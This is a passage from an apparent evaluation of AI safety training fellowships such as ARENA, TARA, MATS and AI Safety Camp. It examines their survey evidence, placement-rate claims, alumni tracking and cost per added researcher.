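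Another six fellows in ARENA 8.0 were applying for a safety job when the course ended, and two of them said the opportunity had come directly from being at ARENA or in its office. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither had a job yet, but they are better evidence of an effect on careers than the six confirmed offers. ARENA 7.0 had one such case.

ARENA also asks fellows how sure they are that AI safety is the right field for them. The average rose from 7.4 to 8.7 in the latest cohort, ARENA 8.0, which ARENA takes as a sign that the course helps people test their fit. All three cohorts finished between 8.4 and 8.7, and the rise was largest in ARENA 8.0 mainly because its fellows started with more doubts. A course that tests fit well should also put some people off. One of the 26 did not plan to work directly in AI safety, and that person intended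 to work on its overlap with biosecurity. ARENA publishes only averages for this question, so they could hide a few people who became less sure.

### The same exercises on Saturdays and online

Two other programmes have taught ARENA's material in cheaper formats. TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, is for people in the Asia-Pacific region who can't leave a job or a degree. Its first 21 fellows met in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays between March and May 2025, from 9.30am to 5pm. They worked in pairs with help from a remote teaching assistant, and studied for nearly three and a half more hours in a normal week.

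Each Saturday, TARA covered about one day of the ARENA course. The full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks, so the organisers left out reinforcement learning. TARA took a deposit of 150 Australian dollars from each fellow and returned 165 to those who attended at least ten sessions and completed a project. Nineteen of the 21 fellows did both.

TARA asked these 19 how likely they would have been to complete the ARENA curriculum on their own. The average answer was 41.8%, and nine put their chances at 30% or lower. If these estimates are accurate, about eight of the 19 would have finished without TARA.

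That comparison somewhat favours TARA, because the question was about the whole ARENA curriculum and TARA taught only part of it. Fellows who had just enjoyed the course may also have answered in its favour. But people tend to overestimate how much they will study in their spare time, so the real figure could be even lower.

ARENA's estimate of 9.6 weeks assumes that a person studying alone would finish the material. If ARENA's fellows are like TARA's, many of them would have given up in the second or third week and would not have learned the material without the course. One fellow in ARENA 8.0 similarly credited the course less with speed than with "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

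TARA's weekly survey asked something more concrete than ARENA's scale did, which was whether fellows could explain the week's main ideas to a newcomer. Most were moderately to very confident that they could, but TARA had no matching answers from before the course, so it can't report a gain. Its organisers estimate that the format keeps at least 70% of the quality of existing programmes at a much lower price. The surveys can't support that estimate, because ARENA and TARA asked different questions.

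TARA has grown quickly. Kyriacos (2026), in *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes*, reported about 75 people across six cities in the first round of 2026, with reinforcement learning in the curriculum. TARA reported that six months after the first cohort, 29% had won places on further fellowships and 29% had moved into safety roles. Broeren (2026), in *Zac Broeren's Quick takes*, gives a later count, in which nine out of 15 graduates had done one or the other within a year. Since 19 people graduated and TARA did not track four of them, the true share is between 47% and 68%.

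The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp had less contact than either. Its 12 fellows studied at home for five weeks, about half of them part-time, and met in Finland only for a final project week. One teacher was available online for three or four hours a day. The organisers encouraged pair programming and offered to match partners, but fellows programmed in pairs only a few times. They lived as many as 16 time zones apart, worked at different speeds, and barely knew one another because the organisers had planned no regular social events.

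The bootcamp still went well by its own measures. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* reports that 8% of participants dropped out, satisfaction averaged 9 out of 10, and every self-rating rose. About half the fellows were working in AI safety, some of them part-time, by the time the organisers wrote. Selection probably explains part of this. The organisers chose 13 people from about 80 applicants, asked in interviews how committed they were, and saw it as a good sign if they were willing to fly to Finland at their own expense. Such people are more likely than most to finish a course on their own, without a bootcamp.

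### Teaching, structure or the shared office

Fellows at ARENA get teaching, a timetable that other people help them keep to, and a desk at LISA, the shared office. The surveys measure the combined effect of all three. Comparisons with the other formats help separate these effects, but only roughly, because the participants differed as well as the courses.

The office is probably the least important of the three for learning the material. TARA's fellows met in borrowed rooms and the Finnish fellows were at home, yet nearly all of them finished, and the Finnish self-ratings rose. ARENA's fellows did rate the value of being at LISA at 9.4 out of 10, and one in the previous cohort doubted that they would have succeeded remotely. But much of their praise was for lunches and chance conversations with researchers, which are more useful for finding a job or choosing a research topic than for learning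 PyTorch. When asked for their most valuable gain, 12 of the 26 ARENA 8.0 fellows mentioned personal connections and 18 mentioned skills. Four found the office crowded enough to affect their concentration.

The weekly estimates give some evidence that the teaching helped, and not only the routine. The office and daily routine were the same throughout ARENA 8.0, but fellows thought that a week of reinforcement learning had saved them 2.3 weeks of study and a week of evaluations only 0.3. If the routine alone explained the savings, they should have been more even. Fellows were also particularly positive about the teaching in the reinforcement-learning week, although some found its lectures rushed. However, people studying alone may get stuck longest on hard material, in which case a timetable and a good teacher would both help most in the same week.

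Structure seems to matter most for whether people finish. TARA provided it through a weekly appointment, a partner and a refundable deposit. The Finnish organisers relied mainly on regular individual conversations, in which they reassured stressed fellows and sometimes cut their workload.

Structure is also cheap to provide. TARA's first cohort cost 899 Australian dollars per fellow, or less than £500, and one more fellow would have cost 382 dollars. Those figures are low partly because volunteers and people paid from other grants did the organising, as one organiser acknowledged in a comment on *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline by Meeting People Where*. The organiser still expected the format to be 5 to 15 times cheaper than in-person fellowships. That makes TARA a very good substitute for ARENA for a software engineer who wants to learn the material while keeping a job. It is a weaker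 substitute for someone who already has the skills and needs to meet employers. TARA's organisers say they gave their first fellows too few connections and too little help with what to do next.

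## Alumni surveys and career tracking: where former fellows work

Three of the eight programmes advertise a placement rate, each at least 75%. The others publish counts, lists of names or, in ARENA's case, the number of job offers on the last day. These claims are based on surveys of former fellows and searches of public records such as LinkedIn profiles. Both methods tend to miss people who have left the field, so most of the rates are probably too high, though it is hard to say by how much.

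### What each programme claims

AI Safety Camp has no placement rate of its own, so the table uses an estimate from Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*.

| Programme | Claim | Who is counted | Where the claim appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 80% work in AI safety, 10% are founders | Fellows from before 2025 | Appeal for 2026 funding |
| Astra | Over 80% work full-time in AI safety | First cohort (2024) | Call for applications, 2026 |
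| LASR Labs | 90% have gone on to work in AI safety or security | Earlier cohorts, number not given | Call for applications, 2026 |
| ERA | 27 named alumni with their employers | Chosen from more than 200 fellows | Website |
| PIBBSS | "Multiple" researchers moved into AI safety | 2024 cohort | Review of the 2024 programme |
| SPAR | About 80 people in full-time safety jobs | Everyone in any Kairos programme | Funding announcement, 2026 |
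| AI Safety Camp | 5% to 10% plausibly become safety researchers | Participants | Commissioned assessment, 2024 |

Kidd made the MATS claim when asking for donations. The pre-2025 group has roughly 310 people: about 157 from the first four rounds (estimated from the response rate of a 2024 survey), 63 from winter 2023–24, and 90 from summer 2024 (according to Kidd in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*). Some people attended twice, so the true number is a little lower. The claim therefore means that about 250 people work in AI safety and about 30 are founders.

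MATS has not always included the 2025 cutoff with its employment figure. In one call for applications to the summer 2026 round, MATS gives a total of 446 fellows and states that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, without mentioning the cutoff. A reader who applied that percentage to all 446 would get about 357 people in the field, over 100 more than the original claim supports. Another call for the same round, which MATS sent to a mailing list for language researchers, includes the cutoff.

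The cutoff matters because newer alumni seem to have a lower rate. MATS now reports 75% for everyone who took part before 2026. If that means 75% of 446 people, and 80% of the older 310 are still in the field, then only about 64% of the 2025 fellows are. The 2025 fellows may have had less time to find a job. Larger cohorts may have included more people unsure about the field, or some of the older fellows may have left since Kidd's appeal. A rate measured one year after each cohort finished would help separate these explanations.

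The definition of a founder also changes. Kidd counts people who founded organisations or teams, while the mailing-list version refers to co-founders of active start-ups. Someone who sets up a new team inside Google DeepMind fits only the first definition, yet MATS gives 10% for both. There are also probably fewer new organisations than founders, because co-founders of the same company are counted separately.

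Constellation planned for about 20 fellows in Astra's first cohort, so Astra's rate of "over 80%" would mean at least 17 people, and one fellow changing jobs would move the rate by five points. These fellows finished in 2024 and have had two years to find work.

LASR Labs reports that 90% of alumni "have gone on to work" in the field. This could include someone who took a six-month safety contract in 2024 and now works in another industry. LASR lists destinations including the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), OpenAI and the EU's AI Act office, and says some alumni are doing safety research as part of a doctorate. It doesn't say how it collected this information or how many alumni it could not trace.

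ERA names 27 people, at most 13% of its fellows. The count of 27 is a minimum, because ERA presents the list as a selection. The list is also somewhat out of date. It places Claire Dennis at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but a profile higher up the same page lists her as working on AI governance at Microsoft.

PIBBSS describes its fellows' career changes qualitatively. It had worried that experts from distant fields would not commit to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. After its first fellowship, in 2022, it reported "preliminary positive evidence" that it could change people's paths. After the 2024 round, it reported that multiple early- and mid-career researchers had moved into AI safety. That cohort had only 12 fellows, so PIBBSS could have published what each of them did next.

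### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

The most detailed evidence on careers comes from a survey that MATS ran in early to mid 2024 and published that September. It covered the first four rounds, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. MATS received 72 responses, from 46% of those eligible. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for another 40%, and a doctorate for 20%.

Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS adds these together to get 78%. Independent researchers may have a year's grant and a clear agenda, or they may be between jobs and living on savings. One respondent described life as an independent researcher as "incredibly grueling and lonesome". If only posts at an organisation count as placements, the rate is 49%.

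The broader definition also makes it harder to tell whether a programme changed fellows' careers. MATS asked fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort what they would have done without the programme, and reported that 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor. The 2024 survey's definition would have counted them as working in the field anyway. Another 21% said they would have taken a technology job unrelated to alignment, so for them a later safety job is much better evidence that MATS influenced their careers.

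About 39 of the 72 respondents (54%) had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer, or at most 25 people, about a third of all respondents. Only 8% said MATS had not helped them progress, while 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills and 38% said it had given them "legible career capital", meaning evidence of ability that an employer can easily recognise.

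Among respondents, 82% said the other fellows were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. This gives some support to the in-person format, since it is probably easier to get to know 60 people in person than on video calls. Through MATS, 63% had met a research collaborator and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made no connections of the kinds listed in the survey. Almost half (46%) said they would have benefited from more connections to collaborators, and 39% from job recommendations.

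MATS also asked whether the programme had done any harm, which few other programmes seem to do. Most respondents said no. An engineer thought they would probably have improved more by staying in their old machine-learning job, and another respondent said the programme had slightly strained their relationship with a PhD supervisor. A third respondent found the experience slightly negative overall and lost some interest in the field. When asked about career plans, one person said they had been applying for safety positions for years and had begun to doubt that they would add much. The survey therefore reached some people who had fared badly, though it probably missed most of them.

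### Former fellows who work on capabilities

Critics worry that these programmes train people who then do capabilities work, which helps to make AI more powerful. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents did capabilities work, then corrected this to 1.4%, or one person. Of the five people originally counted, two had not completed MATS in the period covered, and two answered in September 2024, after the data for the statistics had been collected. Including the two late answers would give three out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS says this would be misleading because it leaves out other alumni who also answered late.

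The objection is fair, but the figure can't settle the question because it could be 1.4%, 4.1% or 7% depending on how four people are classified. People on safety teams at AI companies mostly chose the alignment category, and a few ticked both. MATS's longer-term career data suggest a higher share in capabilities, with about one alum there for every eight in safety jobs, or 10% of alumni if 80% work in safety. Clay tracked former fellows through LinkedIn and estimated that about 4.5% worked outside an explicit safety team at frontier labs, the companies building the most advanced models. Some of those people may do legal or policy work, so this estimate measures something slightly different from the share in capabilities.

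### How far missing answers could move the rate

More than half of the alumni did not answer the 2024 survey. Let r be the response rate and p the share of respondents who work in the field. If none of the people who stayed silent work in the field, the true share is

r × p

and if all of them do, it is

r × p + (1 − r)

With a 46% response rate and 78% of respondents reporting a positive outcome, the true share among all alumni lies between 36% and 90%. Using the 80% that MATS advertises, the range would be 37% to 91%. The width of the range always equals the share of alumni who did not respond, here 54 percentage points, regardless of what the respondents report. MATS would need answers from 90% of its alumni to narrow it to 10 points.

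Neither limit is realistic. Some people ignore surveys because they are busy with a safety job, and others because they have lost interest in AI safety and in MATS. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be in the field, the true rate in 2024 would have been 57%. That ratio is a guess, but it seems more reasonable than assuming the two groups were identical.

MATS could look up where the fellows missing from the survey worked. Kidd wrote after the survey that MATS was separately researching where each former fellow worked, since this is usually public, and promised to include longer-term data in the next evaluation. The 80% figure may well come from that research, which would give it a much better basis than the survey, but MATS does not appear to have published the evaluation. In September 2026 MATS, which directs tens of millions of dollars a year towards AI safety research,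 was advertising for someone to set up reliable data collection on what fellows do next. The advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), acknowledges that MATS's understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be".

### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. It received 123 answers, mostly from recent cohorts, and MATS gives no response rate, so the calculation above is impossible. The analysts warn that the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni and should be treated as an upper bound. Respondents described how the programme had helped them:

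| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skills are the most frequently named benefit in the table, which is a better guide than the written summary because it gives the counts. The summary describes connections and résumés as dominant and skills as less common. That would be defensible if it grouped all contacts and credentials together, since résumés, connections and references total 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skills, although some people named more than one benefit.

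The distinction matters to a funder because better skills let a fellow do research they could not have done before, while a stronger résumé mainly helps them win a job that someone equally good might have filled. Kidd gave a similar explanation in a podcast interview with Haimes, saying that many MATS alumni, apart from being "overdetermined to be great researchers", succeed because they get references from the top advisers. "Overdetermined" means that they had several sufficient reasons to do well. If Kidd is right, many would have become good researchers without MATS, and the programme mainly helped funders and employers notice them sooner.

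The employment figures in the 2025 breakdown are not usable. Across its cohorts, it counts 101 of 106 respondents at an AI safety organisation and 86 at a frontier lab. The categories must overlap, but it is still very hard to believe that 81% of respondents, including all 18 in one group, worked at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The accompanying text gives only 50% to 80% or more at safety organisations, which suggests that someone miscoded the answers.

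The survey's timing would be a problem even if the data were clean. Thirty-three of the 106 were in the summer 2025 programme or what appears to be its extension, and the survey went out around when the main programme ended. Many of those 33 were probably still funded by MATS. If they counted MATS as their safety employer, they were recorded as successes before they had looked for a job.

### What the extension led to

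A smaller MATS review of fellows from the spring 2024 extension shows that "working in AI safety" can cover a wide range of positions. MATS reports that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months and another 22% did some safety-related work. Only 6% had a post at a technical safety organisation, while 33% were independent researchers, 22% were PhD students, and 17% had found no employment by December 2024.

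The percentages fit a group of 18 people, of whom 11 would have been working full-time on safety. They match exactly if those 11 were six independent researchers, four doctoral students and one employee of a safety organisation. MATS does not say it calculated the 61% this way, so the match may be a coincidence. Even if it is, at most a few of the 11 can have had the kind of job that readers probably imagine when they see a placement rate.

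Most of these fellows wanted to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. They had already completed the main programme and several months of extra funding, but the measurement was still early, so it doesn't show that they failed. A PhD student in 2024 may be at Anthropic by 2027. Rates measured at five months and at two years are therefore hardly comparable, and LASR and Astra publish only the later kind or give no date.

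### Publications

In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or after MATS. Most commonly, they had posted on LessWrong (45%), an online forum where much of the field discusses its work. Forum posts can be influential, but they don't need anyone's approval, and they range from reports on months of experiments to ideas written up in an afternoon.

MATS also reports that for 78% of respondents, the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is unrelated to the 78% working in the field. It presumably means about 38 of the roughly 49 people who had published, since 78% of all 72 would be 56. "Possibly" is a weak claim, because a fellow who thinks there was a 20% chance that the paper would not have existed could honestly choose it, as could one who puts the chance at 45%. MATS did not separate these answers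 from "probably".

The smaller effects are a little easier to interpret. Ten percent of alumni said MATS brought publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said it made their work much better. All of these are fellows' guesses about what they would have done without three months with a mentor, which is hard to imagine accurately.

Publication rates in the 2025 survey depended strongly on how long ago respondents had taken part. In the fourth to seventh cohorts, 75% had published something since MATS, compared with 36% in the summer 2025 programme. A paper started in June is rarely out by September, so the lower rate doesn't mean that fellows were getting worse. About a third of all 106 respondents had a paper at a top conference.

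MATS fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers with more than 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37, meaning that 37 papers have at least 37 citations each. With 446 fellows, that is about one paper for every three people. LASR has about the same ratio by design, since three or four fellows write each paper together over 13 weeks. The two ratios are only loosely comparable, because LASR counts preprints, while MATS papers often have outside co-authors and draw on extensions of six months or more. In 2025, LASR had papers at NeurIPS and won a best paper award at a workshop of ICML, another leading machine-learning conference.

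PIBBSS's review of its 2024 fellowship quotes a mentor who considered one fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability). That is a good result for somebody new to the field, but few programmes would publish such a modest assessment.

### Following careers through public records

Searching public records avoids survey non-response but finds only people who appear in those records. Clay's dataset, with 647 profiles from nine fellowships, is the largest for these programmes and the only one that applies the same method to several of them. It covers three of the eight programmes compared here: MATS (218 profiles), ERA (84) and PIBBSS (31). The other six in the dataset include the GovAI fellowship, run by the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Tarbell, which trains journalists.

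Clay found that about 80% of the former fellows were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. This is close to MATS's own figure, which is some reassurance that MATS isn't exaggerating. The reassurance is limited, though, because Clay produced the number quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement rather than a formal definition to decide who counted. Clay calls the number directional, and some of the 647 were still in a fellowship at the time.

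The bigger problem is that Clay included only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimates is a third to a half of all alumni. The programmes' own totals suggest similar coverage, with 49% at MATS and roughly 42% at both ERA and PIBBSS. Alumni looking for safety jobs have more reason to list the fellowship than those who now work in unrelated fields. Some senior researchers may also remove it, perhaps to avoid messages from strangers, but they are probably a smaller group.

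Clay's figure has the same limits as a survey. If Clay found half of the alumni and 80% of those are in the field, the true share is between 40% and 90%, depending on where the rest work. If Clay found a third, it is between 27% and 93%. The MATS survey gives a similar figure, but that doesn't narrow these ranges much, since the same people may be missing from both.

In 2026, Kairos had an AI agent look up everyone in its records to find out what people from SPAR and its other programmes were doing. Staff then checked each person the agent had found in a full-time safety job and counted only those at organisations they considered committed to the mission, which left about 80 people.

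Manual checks remove people the agent wrongly counted, but they don't recover those it missed, for instance because they have a common name or no public profile. Kairos is therefore right to call the figure conservative. The figure is also hard to turn into a rate, since Kairos doesn't say how many people it searched for or how many of the 80 came from SPAR. If 1,000 people had been through its programmes, the share would be 8%. Comparing that with LASR's 90% would be unfair, because many SPAR fellows are undergraduates who could not have taken a full-time job yet.

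Kairos believes that its programmes were the main cause of a large fraction of these careers. It notes that many of the 80 had taken part only in Kairos programmes, and that it reaches people early. That rules out another fellowship as the explanation for them, but an interested student might have read the same papers and applied for the same job without Kairos. Kairos also drew on surveys from before and after its programmes, but it has not published them with the estimate.

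AI Safety Camp has relied on its organisers' knowledge of their alumni. In an early appeal for funds, it listed the jobs that former participants had taken and cautioned that these were only the ones it knew about. It counted $613,000 in later grants to projects from the camp, less than half of the $1.4 million in a more recent appeal. Some of the increase may come from better records. When one former participant commented that a grant for their project was missing, an organiser added that the list had also left out two of the four alumni working at Apollo Research. Missing half the alumni at a single well-known employer suggests that the camp was missing a good many others.

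### Estimates that start from everyone who took part

Arb Research, a consultancy, combined a survey with tracking to estimate that 5% to 10% of AI Safety Camp participants plausibly become AI safety researchers, or about 8 to 15 people in an edition of 150. Arb was trying to count only new researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, whereas the placement rates of 80% or 90% include everyone who works in it. A programme with an 80% placement rate could therefore score below 5% on Arb's measure if nearly all the fellows it placed would have joined the field anyway.

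Arb may not be fully independent. Holton and Yagudin disclose that the camp's organisers commissioned the assessment and could comment before publication, and that both of Arb's directors, including Yagudin, are former camp participants. However, Holton carried out the investigation independently, and a consultancy trying to flatter its client would probably have chosen a higher number.

BlueDot Impact, which runs an introductory course and is not one of the eight programmes, published a more complete count. Its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* covers all 342 participants and records what they were doing at the start. Eighteen worked on AI safety roughly full-time before the course and 123, including those 18, did so afterwards, a placement rate of 36% (BlueDot gives 37%). Subtracting the 18 leaves 105 people who moved into the field.

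BlueDot then read those 105 people's applications. Eighty-five had already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so, so the course may mostly have sped up their entry into the field. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. These 20 are only 6% of all participants, which is within Arb's range for AI Safety Camp. Application forms are much better evidence of people's earlier intentions than their memories are, because they wrote the forms before they knew how things would turn out. MATS, LASR and the others have such forms for every fellow they have admitted.

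### How fellows move between programmes

Clay's data are more reliable on movement between fellowships than on employment, since a profile either lists a second fellowship or does not. The 139 people (21.5%) who had done more than one took them in a different order depending on the programme:

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another before | Did another after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
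| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

One in five ERA fellows went on to another fellowship, about three times the share at MATS. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the ERA figure is based on only 17 people. MATS fellows were more likely to have done a fellowship before joining, but that difference could be due to chance. The PIBBSS percentages represent five and three people, so they mean very little.

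ERA therefore seems to be an earlier step for many of its fellows, which surprised Clay, because ERA is about as prestigious and competitive as the other fellowships. Its focus on governance may be part of the reason. Thirteen people had moved directly between ERA and the GovAI fellowship, more than twice as many as between ERA and MATS. ERA fellows who want to work on policy have several further fellowships open to them, whereas technical fellows who have finished MATS may have few better options than a job.

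Thirteen people also list both SPAR and MATS. Nine list AI Safety Camp and MATS, seven list ARENA and MATS, and six list ERA and MATS. Clay's counts don't distinguish which programme came first, and some people do MATS first. One respondent to the 2024 survey was already a MATS alumnus while working on an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp. The true numbers are probably higher, since people are less likely to list a part-time remote programme than one with a well-known name.

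These figures can't show how many SPAR fellows reach MATS. Clay searched nine fellowships, not including SPAR, so SPAR fellows appear only if they also attended one of the nine. SPAR has more than 400 fellows a round, so the 13 people could be a tiny fraction of those who tried to reach MATS.

Clay finds it somewhat inefficient that 11% of fellows do another fellowship afterwards. A counterargument is that people need different amounts of time to change careers, and two three-month programmes may suit someone who is not ready for a job after the first. Students do several internships for much the same reason. The second place is probably well used if the fellow wants a new mentor or a different research area. If they mainly need money to live on while they finish a project, a small grant would be cheaper and would leave a desk and a mentor for somebody else.

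### Why placement rates cannot rank the programmes

A feeder programme, one whose fellows often go on to another fellowship, will usually have a lower placement rate than a final-stage programme even if it does its job equally well. Suppose a remote programme takes 100 students. Twenty go on to a full-time fellowship, and 16 of them then find safety jobs. Of the other 80, eight find safety jobs directly and the rest finish their degrees. The remote programme's placement rate is 24%, while the full-time fellowship can report 80% for the same 20 people. If the remote programme had counted while those 20 were still in the second fellowship, it would have reported 8%.

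The later programme also benefits because the earlier one filters its applicants. People who apply to MATS after SPAR have had three months to find out whether they like research, and most of those who hated it have gone elsewhere. Their departure lowers SPAR's rate and raises MATS's, although finding out early that they dislike research is a good outcome.

When two programmes count the same job, there is no obvious way to divide the credit. For example, MATS quotes on its home page a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had mentors at both SPAR and MATS. SPAR may have persuaded this person to try research, and MATS may have made them employable.

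The programmes also have different aims. MATS mainly aims to speed people up because, as Kidd explained in a reply to Arb's assessment, producing a researcher takes a long time and many drop out along the way. Kidd thought the realistic alternative for many MATS fellows was to get a small grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. People in that position are already committed, so one should expect them to have a high placement rate. AI Safety Camp and SPAR look for people who may never have considered the field, and Kairos describes its focus as the top of the funnel.

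Kairos now thinks its most promising people, perhaps the top tenth of fellows at SPAR, start to have an impact within five to nine months, compared with its earlier estimate of one to three years. It attributes the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, with more people leaving university or well-paid jobs to work on AI safety immediately. If Kairos is right, placement rates measured six months after a programme will rise across the field between 2024 and 2026, even if no programme has improved.

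## Cost-effectiveness models: from cost per participant to cost per added researcher

Two numbers determine what it costs to add one researcher to the field:

cost per added researcher = cost per participant ÷ share of participants who became researchers because of the programme

A programme that costs $1,000 per participant and adds one researcher for every 20 participants spends $20,000 per added researcher, the same as a programme that costs $10,000 per participant and adds one for every two. Organisers can work out the cost per participant from their accounts, but they usually have to guess what share of participants became researchers because of the programme. Only one of the 17 programmes audited in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* had published a fully loaded cost per outcome of any kind.

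### The AI Safety Camp estimate

Arb Research estimated that AI Safety Camp spends $12,000 to $30,000 for each researcher it adds. It assumed that the camp has 100 participants a year and a yearly budget of $60,000 to $300,000, and that 5% to 10% of participants become researchers because of it. The low budget with the low share gives five researchers at $12,000 each, and the high budget with the high share gives ten at $30,000 each. The other two combinations give $6,000, which Arb calls optimistic, and $60,000, which it calls pessimistic. The narrower range makes sense if a camp with a larger budget turns more of its participants into researchers. That is plausible, since the extra money would pay for stipends and support, but Arb offers no evidence for it.

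The share is by far the weakest input. Arb looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which ran online. Twenty-one had published nothing before the camp but had published on AI since, not counting their camp project. Arb then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight who had plausibly changed direction. With so few people, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. In Arb's survey of alumni, four of the 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research.

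| Share added | How Arb got it | Cost at $600 per participant | Cost at $3,000 per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 4 of all 249 alumni, assuming none of the silent ones changed course | $37,000 | $187,000 |
| 7.9% | 8 of 101 tracked | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| 16.7% | 4 of 24 survey respondents | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| 20.8% | 21 of 101 tracked, before removing experienced people | $2,900 | $14,000 |

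Arb trusts the 7.9% figure most, and gives a 70% chance that the true share is between 5% and 10%. The share could easily be lower, because the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety and some of the eight might have published without it. It could also be higher, because the figure excludes people who do useful safety work without publishing. The budget is a smaller source of doubt. The $1,260 per participant that the camp requested for its twelfth edition gives $12,600 to $25,200 per added researcher, well inside Arb's range.

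These figures exclude participants' time. If that time is worth $3,000 per participant, or $20 an hour, and 5% to 10% of participants become researchers because of the camp, it adds $30,000 to $60,000 to the cost per added researcher. Participants therefore contribute at least as much as donors, although in return they get some research done and test their interest in the field.

### Two other published figures

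ML4Good runs free eight-day residential bootcamps for people who have taken a first step into AI safety, such as an online course. The audit prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment in 2026. In a comment on *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, its staff say the assessment includes a fully loaded cost per outcome, a survey response rate and an attempt to extrapolate to people who did not answer. They also chose their outcome measures before surveying alumni. They had no comparison group, but aim to have one for the next cohort.

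An ML4Good bootcamp costs roughly €30,000 for about 20 participants, or €1,500 each. If every bootcamp added about one researcher, ML4Good's cost per added researcher would match the top of Arb's range for AI Safety Camp. Many participants hope to get a place on a fellowship, though, and if that counts as an outcome, the cost per outcome will look much lower than the cost per added researcher.

The cost-effectiveness figure for Future Academy, an earlier career programme, can't be meaningfully compared with Arb's $12,000 because the units differ. The programme cost $229,726 including salaries, or about $11,000 per fellow, and its organisers reported a cost of about $10,000 per "counterfactual expected career contribution". That implies about 23 contributions from 21 fellows, which is possible because a contribution is a score for how much good someone's career is likely to do, and one very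 promising fellow can earn several points.

### The break-even calculation for MATS

At Kidd's figure of $40,800 for each additional fellow, MATS adds fewer researchers per dollar than the camp. Even if every fellow became a researcher because of MATS, the cost per added researcher would be above the top of Arb's main range for the camp.

| Share of MATS fellows added | Cost per added researcher | Multiple of the camp's $30,000 |
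|---|---|---|
| 100% | $40,800 | 1.4 |
| 50% | $81,600 | 2.7 |
| 21% | $194,000 | 6.5 |
| 10% | $408,000 | 13.6 |

The 21% is the share of fellows in winter 2023–24 who said they would otherwise have taken a technology job unrelated to alignment. Some of them might have moved into safety later, and some who gave other answers might never have done so, but it is the closest available figure to a measured value. Including the extension would raise the average cost to roughly $74,000 and every figure in the table by about 80%.

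MATS could still add more researchers per dollar than the camp if Arb badly overestimated the share of participants who become researchers because of the camp. If that share is only 1.6%, at $3,000 per participant, MATS would match the camp's cost per added researcher if 22% of its fellows became researchers because of MATS. Otherwise, the case for MATS has to depend on something other than the number of researchers it adds.

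MATS may add better researchers. If half of its fellows count as added researchers, each would have to be worth 2.7 of the camp's for the two programmes to be equally cost-effective. Nobody has measured this, and Arb chose not to judge the quality of anyone's research. Arb described Fabien Roger as representative of the eight people the camp seemed to have redirected, and he went on to Redwood Research, a well-regarded safety organisation. If he is representative, the camp's researchers aren't obviously weaker than those from MATS.

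The required difference in quality is much smaller if the same donors will also pay the researchers' salaries. Using records from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, Arb estimated that supporting a safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. Over five years, training and salary together come to $430,000 for a researcher from the camp and $481,600 for one from MATS, assuming that half of MATS fellows are added researchers. The MATS researcher then needs to be only 12% better, or 88% better if a tenth of fellows are added researchers. But many safety researchers end up at AI companies or in government, where donors don't pay their salaries, so the original multiples apply to them.

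Kidd's main argument is that MATS gets people into the field sooner. Suppose that each researcher works for ten years, and that fellows who would have entered the field anyway start a year earlier because of MATS. If MATS adds five researchers out of every ten fellows, counting the earlier starts raises the gain only slightly, from 50 research-years to 55. If it adds only one in ten, the gain rises from 10 to 19. Acceleration therefore matters most if the majority of fellows would have become researchers anyway.

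A one-year acceleration for everyone is probably too generous an assumption. In 2024, 10% of alumni respondents said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. If the first group saved nine months on average and the second saved three and a half, the average across all respondents is less than a month and a half. MATS could accelerate careers by more than it accelerates publications, but it has not published data on this.

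The research that fellows do during the programme also has some value. A 12-week fellowship is 480 hours, or about a quarter of a working year. At Arb's $80,000 a year, that is worth $19,200, nearly half of the $40,800. Subtracting it leaves $21,600 for training, so MATS would match $30,000 per added researcher if it added 72% of its fellows to the field. By the same method, however, a camp participant's 150 hours are worth $6,000, at least twice what the camp spends on them. The method probably overvalues newcomers' research, an hour of which is likely worth much less than an hour of a funded researcher's. This probably applies to many MATS fellows too.

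### Apollo Research and Timaeus

The most persuasive argument for MATS is that its alumni have started organisations. Kidd gives Apollo Research and Timaeus as examples. Timaeus works on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains.

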